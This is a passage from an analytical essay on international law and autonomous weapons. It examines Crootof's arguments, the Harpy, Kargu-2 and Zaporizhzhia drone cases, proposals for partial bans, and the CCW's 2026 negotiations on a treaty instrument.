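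Felix Boor and Karsten Nowrot, two lawyers at the University of Hamburg, raised a more practical problem in Völkerrechtsblog's *Identifying even more common ground* (2015). They doubted that Harpy could often be used lawfully, because radars also have civilian uses and a mobile military radar may be operating near a hospital or a school. Careful parameters can reduce the risk that Harpy fails to distinguish civilian radars from military ones. But they can't ensure that an attack is proportionate, because a radar's signal doesn't reveal what is next to it. Commanders would need good intelligence about the whole search area, and Crootof doesn't show how often they would have it.

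Boor and Nowrot also wrote that armed forces operated both of Crootof's examples, Harpy and the Korean sentry gun, semi-autonomously. That fits reports about the sentry gun but appears to be wrong about Harpy. Crootof's post presents Harpy as the alternative to a supervised weapon, and Scharre and Horowitz found that no person chooses or monitors its targets. Boor and Nowrot's conclusion, that autonomous weapons "must not be exploited to their full potential", is still close to Crootof's limit. A decade after this exchange, Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, thought that scholars had paid too little attention to why and how the law might need to change.

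### Kargu-2 in Libya

Crootof's argument about distinction is easiest to accept for a weapon that can detect only radar. Drones that recognise objects in a camera image could attack a much wider range of things, including people. The Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, became the best-known example after *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) presented a report to the UN Security Council.

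The report describes forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreating during fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. According to the passage reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The panel also said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to their operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

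The passage doesn't establish that a machine killed people autonomously, although many readers took it as the first such case. It lists several kinds of weapon without attributing any particular attack to a Kargu-2, and it doesn't specify whether anyone died, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out. KPBS (2021) reported that the drone also has a manual mode, so its presence alone doesn't show how the attackers used it. The lack of a data link doesn't show that the drone selected its own target either, since a HARM needs no link after launch even though its crew has picked the radar. Only the word "find" implies that the drone searched for a target.

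STM's statements are hard to reconcile. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* cites the company as saying that the Kargu used machine learning to "select and engage targets". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that, after the UN report came out, the company denied the drone could strike autonomously. Under Crootof's definition, what the drone can do matters more than what happened near Tripoli. If it can select and attack targets alone, it is autonomous even if its operators in Libya chose every target by hand.

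If the drone did attack the retreating troops by itself, the argument Crootof suggests about the wounded would apply, because the panel gave no indication that the drone could recognise soldiers who were surrendering or badly hurt.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

A case from 2026 is better documented, although most public accounts rely on one *New York Times* report. On 6 July a small, winged Russian drone called the Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall, and the fragments killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) gives their ages as 19, 41 and 48.

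Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets software choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), summarising the *Times* report, says experts think these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

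The investigators work for one side in the war, but physical wreckage with readable code is much stronger evidence than the UN panel's two sentences. It is still uncertain how narrowly people had aimed the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had given the aircraft its direction. If they sent it to one petrol station and the software only steered the last stretch, it was a guided munition by Scharre and Horowitz's test. It worked like Harpy, with a camera instead of a radar receiver, if they sent it to a district with a list of things to look for. The investigators' conclusion supports the second reading.

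On that reading, Crootof's rules would count heavily against the attack. A petrol station in a city is ordinarily a civilian object, and its shape doesn't show whether an army is using it. The commander would also be responsible for every object in the district that the software might recognise, most of which would have people nearby. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, claims more broadly that autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan can't reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. If so, by Crootof's reasoning it would be unlawful to use them in cities, though not necessarily elsewhere.

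The drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for an object, and the three bystanders it killed do not appear to have been its target. Neither this case nor the Libyan one shows a drone selecting a person to attack without an operator's order, although the panel's reference to retreating troops leaves the possibility open. Roff wrote in 2016 that no state had publicly supported using autonomous weapons against people.

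Such weapons are also easy to overcount, because many drones now finish an attack alone after a person has picked the target. In November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, described drones and missiles that lock on to a target automatically and keep going after they lose contact with their operator. Those abilities alone would not make them autonomous under Crootof's definition. The study also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets, and weapons that can do this would meet the definition.

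## The proposed ban: what existing weapons imply, and how its advocates reply

Crootof draws two conclusions, one legal and one political, from the fact that armed forces had autonomous weapons long before Russia's drones.

### From existing use to lawfulness

The first inference has four steps:

1. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx and Harpy.
2. Hardly anyone criticises that use as illegal.
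3. So at least some of it is lawful.
4. A weapon is inherently unlawful only if every use of it is illegal, so autonomous weapons as a class are not inherently unlawful.

The fourth step follows from the third by definition. The third is weaker, because it treats silence as evidence that something is lawful. International law sometimes allows this. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a state's failure to object over time may show that it accepts a practice as lawful, if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

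Both conditions are doubtful here. Crootof's main claim is that almost no one had noticed that autonomous weapons existed, and people can hardly approve of something they haven't noticed. Governments did know about the Phalanx, but Crootof also argues that only the force using a weapon knows whether it is running autonomously or under supervision. If so, other governments couldn't have objected to autonomous use, because they couldn't see it. They also had little reason to object to guns that shoot at missiles.

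But Crootof's argument does not depend on the lack of complaints. A Phalanx that destroys a missile over empty sea harms no civilians, so it violates neither distinction nor proportionality. One such case is enough for the third step.

A second problem is that Crootof's class is wider than the one advocates called unlawful, which left out ship defences such as the Phalanx. Lawful use of the Phalanx therefore doesn't show that anyone could lawfully use a robot that hunts soldiers. Similarly, armed forces use bullets lawfully, yet states banned explosive bullets in 1868.

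Harpy is harder for advocates to dismiss, because nobody supervises it, but it attacks only radars. For weapons that attack people, Crootof relies on the South Korean sentry gun. She suggests that South Korea might lawfully let it fire by itself, since anyone in certain parts of the demilitarised zone is presumably a combatant or a civilian taking part in hostilities. That presumption is risky, because a defector or a wounded soldier might be there. South Korea also reportedly keeps a person in charge of the gun, so the use Crootof describes is hypothetical. Her argument from existing use therefore doesn't cover the weapons that campaigners feared most.

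In a 2014 paper that Crootof quotes, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic answered that "narrowly constructed hypothetical cases" of lawful use should not legitimise fully autonomous weapons. Crootof replied that this was a policy response to a legal argument, and that the cases were far from hypothetical. She is right about the first point, but the second is true only of weapons that attack objects.

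### The Martens Clause and the delegation of killing

Advocates also rely on the Martens Clause, a provision in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". On a narrow reading, it guides states only where the written law has gaps. A broader reading treats humanity and public conscience as separate legal requirements, so a weapon that violates them is illegal even if it satisfies distinction and proportionality.

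Human Rights Watch and the clinic favoured the broad reading. They argued that robots feel no compassion and cited a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 68 per cent of Americans with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons.

Crootof thinks the clause is a weak argument by itself, because lawyers usually use it to support other reasoning. It also may not apply, since the law of armed conflict and other treaties already govern autonomous weapons. She objects that the survey asked about "completely autonomous" weapons, which respondents may have understood as weapons with no restraints. She also notes that nobody had criticised existing autonomous weapons as inhumane or contrary to the public conscience.

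Her objection to the survey is fair. Her last point has the same fault as the argument from silence, since the public can't have formed a view of weapons that most experts had overlooked. Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* reports that a later Ipsos poll found majorities against such weapons in 18 of 23 countries. Although a majority in a poll doesn't create a legal rule, this result makes it harder to dismiss the opposition as only American or as the product of one questionnaire.

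Peter Asaro makes the more direct argument that the law of armed conflict already requires a person to make "a considered and informed decision" before taking a life, and forbids delegating that decision to an automated process. Crootof replies that no treaty contains such a rule. She thinks custom, if anything, counts against it, because armed forces use many automated weapons that do not meet Asaro's standard and critics rarely object to them on that ground. She regards his principle as a moral claim, or at best a proposal for new law.

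Landmines support her reading. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but campaigners mainly objected that mines are indiscriminate, not that they kill without a human decision.

Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, doubts that there is any delegation of targeting decisions to forbid. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, he argues that humans make C-RAM's targeting decisions because engineers wrote the rules it uses to recognise threats. But the engineers, like Harpy's users, chose only a description of targets, not a particular target. Asaro's principle therefore still makes sense as a new rule, even if Crootof is right that it isn't an existing one.

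### Eight traits of successful bans

Crootof also infers that states are unlikely to agree to a complete ban. She compares nine attempts to prohibit a weapon or a method of warfare, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and finds eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to pass and to work.

| Trait | What earlier cases suggest | Autonomous weapons, according to Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon causes superfluous injury | Helps mainly by arousing public concern | Inconclusive: a robot's bullet wounds like any other |
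| The weapon is inherently indiscriminate | Not enough alone, as nuclear weapons show | Inconclusive: some uses are discriminate |
| The weapon is ineffective | States give up useless weapons more easily | Against: they can react faster than people |
| Other means can achieve the same aim | Temporarily blinding lasers remain legal | Against: nothing else can do some of their tasks |
| The ban is clear and narrow | The chemical weapons treaty lists specific agents | Against: their uses are still emerging and violations are hard to detect |
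| Related rules already exist | Bans on poison preceded the one on chemical weapons | Inconclusive: no directly relevant rules |
| The public and civil society are engaged | Campaigners helped secure the landmine ban | For: a strong and growing campaign |
| Enough states are committed | A ban needs the states that make or use the weapon | Against: few states wanted a ban in 2014, and Britain opposed one |

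Existing weapons account for much of this result. The failed bans mostly targeted weapons that were both highly effective and unique in what they could do, and Crootof thinks the autonomous weapons in service are both. She adds that their deployment has caused no great public outcry. The organised campaign counts in a ban's favour, since its scientists, lawyers and Nobel laureates had brought the subject from science fiction to UN meetings. But campaigning can't replace the consent of the states that own a weapon. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

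The tally is only a rough guide. Crootof doesn't say how much each trait should count, and the first two describe weapons that would be illegal even without a new treaty. She also acknowledges that chemical weapons have proved useful in war but that their ban is nevertheless among the most effective.

In 2015, Crootof thought outsiders would struggle to tell whether a weapon had attacked autonomously. The investigators who recovered readable code from the Russian drones in Ukraine have since shown that it is sometimes possible to tell from the wreckage. State support for a complete ban has also grown, reaching 19 countries by early 2017, according to Inverse.

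Crootof's assessment applies to a complete ban. A ban only on weapons that select people as targets would do better on at least two of the traits. It would be narrower, like the ban on blinding lasers, which did not cover other lasers. Armed forces would also have a substitute, since they could usually attack soldiers with remotely operated drones. But the drones would fail where jamming cuts the link to their operators, so even this ban would put armed forces at some disadvantage.

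Crootof thinks a treaty's definition of autonomous weapons may matter most. States would readily sign a treaty with a very narrow definition, like Britain's, because it would prohibit almost nothing they wanted, but they would reject one broad enough to ban weapons they consider necessary. The drafters could exempt defensive systems or more precise weapons, but she warns that these exemptions would defeat some of the advocates' aims, such as discouraging investment in autonomy. That is a real drawback, but an ordinary one for a treaty. The landmine treaty, for example, doesn't cover anti-tank mines fitted with devices that explode if someone tampers with them.

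### A framework treaty

Crootof still wanted new law soon. Without it, she argued, the law would end up describing whatever armed forces had already chosen to do. States could add a sixth protocol to the CCW or negotiate elsewhere, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions.

Crootof prefers a framework convention. The main treaty would define autonomous weapons and set out general principles, and later protocols would deal with disputed questions one at a time. States could join without committing to much, and could amend one protocol without reopening the rest. She concedes that the main treaty would have little force by itself and might only postpone the hard decisions.

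The protocols could restrict how companies design autonomous weapons or how armed forces use them. She suggests, for example, that a weapon could contact its operator at regular intervals and shut down or destroy itself unless someone renewed their consent. Other rules might forbid human targets or keep the weapons out of cities. A rule against human targets would leave Harpy in service, while the consent rule would force its makers to redesign it.

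### Jenks and the campaign's own definition

Chris Jenks, a legal scholar at Southern Methodist University who had studied drones for the Pentagon, made a sharper version of the criticism. Advocates could answer Crootof by saying her definition was too wide, but Jenks applied the campaign's own definition. According to Inverse, this working definition covered any system that can "select and engage targets without human intervention". Jenks said automated defences such as the Patriot already fitted it. A ban would therefore require states to retire existing weapons as well as forgo new ones, which he considered unrealistic.

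He also accused some states of "willful confusion". A government can look constructive by supporting a ban as long as nobody has agreed what it would prohibit.

Mary Wareham, the campaign's global coordinator, replied that the Patriot was "absolutely not" covered. She said the ban was preemptive and governments would decide the definitions. Human Rights Watch had taken the same position in 2012, treating existing systems as precursors of the weapons it wanted to prohibit. It kept that position in *Making the Case*, a 2016 report with the Harvard clinic whose subtitle called for a preemptive ban.

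Governments settle the definitions in a treaty and can exempt any weapon they like, but Wareham's reply doesn't identify what distinguishes the Patriot from a killer robot. Slijper (2017), in *Where to draw the line*, offers a criterion on behalf of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the campaign. Under this criterion, a killer robot operates without meaningful human control over its critical functions, while a person remains meaningfully involved in operating an "automated" weapon.

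This could exempt a well-supervised Patriot, but it is hard to see how Harpy could be exempt. Slijper lists Harpy as a "fire and forget" weapon with a nine-hour flight time, but declines to draw conclusions about how much control people have over the weapons in the survey. On the most natural reading of PAX's definition, Israel had already been exporting a killer robot for years, so a ban could no longer be entirely preemptive.

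### Prohibiting some and regulating the rest

Other advocates accept a broad definition but would ban only some of the weapons it covers. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and those that attack people. States would regulate the rest by confining them to targets that are military by nature, limiting where and for how long they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring a person to supervise them and be able to intervene.

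Stop Killer Robots now takes a similar position. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. This is a change from early 2017, when Wareham called partial bans "rabbit holes".

The ICRC's more recent papers use the same language of partial prohibition. The title of *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) implies that some autonomous weapons are acceptable, and in August the ICRC published a working paper on a binding instrument to "regulate" them (ICRC, 2026).

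The ICRC accepts most of Crootof's first conclusion, including that autonomous weapons exist and that people can use some of them lawfully, and its proposed rules are much like the protocols she suggested. But it doesn't accept that a weapon is satisfactory just because armed forces already use it. Harpy would meet the ICRC's limit on targets, but it can search for hours with nobody able to intervene, so its makers would have to modify it or its users would have to operate it differently. The ICRC also still wants to ban some autonomous weapons outright, though armed forces depend on these far less than on missile defences. Crootof's case against a complete ban doesn't show that these narrower prohibitions would fail.

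### The CCW's definition and the November 2026 conference

The states in the CCW have also moved towards a broad definition. Their group of governmental experts had a mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like Crootof's, this definition depends on what a weapon can do.

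Harpy fits the definition. The Phalanx probably does too, but the words "identify" and "lethal" leave room for dispute. The gun doesn't establish what an object is, so it identifies targets only if matching an object to a programmed description counts as identifying it. It mostly fires at missiles, but it can also attack aircraft and small boats with people on board, so a government would struggle to argue that it isn't lethal.

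On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed wording may differ from the December draft, because the chair suggested changes to the paragraph containing the definition as late as 31 August, according to the document list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

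The agreement was also weaker than it sounds. Turkey, which has bought Harpy, joined the consensus but said the definition was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey also said that another paragraph permits autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Turkey gave self-protection and navigation as examples, but a government could defend Harpy in the same words, since Harpy's users set the parameters before launch.

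The CCW's members then met in Geneva for a review conference, which ended on 21 November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. By the conference, around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Because the CCW decides by consensus, that majority wasn't enough. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted binding rules, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

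The members finally agreed to draft an international instrument over the next two years, conference chair Julien Thöni explained in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The experts will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing".

Stanciuc writes that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Crootof lists all five, along with Russia and the United States, as users of weapons that are or may be autonomous, so the opposition came largely from states she would have expected to object. But these states resisted any binding rules, even rules that could have let them keep all of those weapons, so reluctance to give up existing weapons can't fully explain their position. The regulatory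 treaty that Crootof considered more realistic than a ban has met the same opposition.

If the talks fail in 2028, the states that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single government could block them. Cox had warned against this because it might produce a treaty without the countries that invest most in the weapons. Such a treaty would be hard to call a success by Crootof's own test, though she thought a ban with few initial members could gain influence if other states gradually came to treat its rules as customary law.
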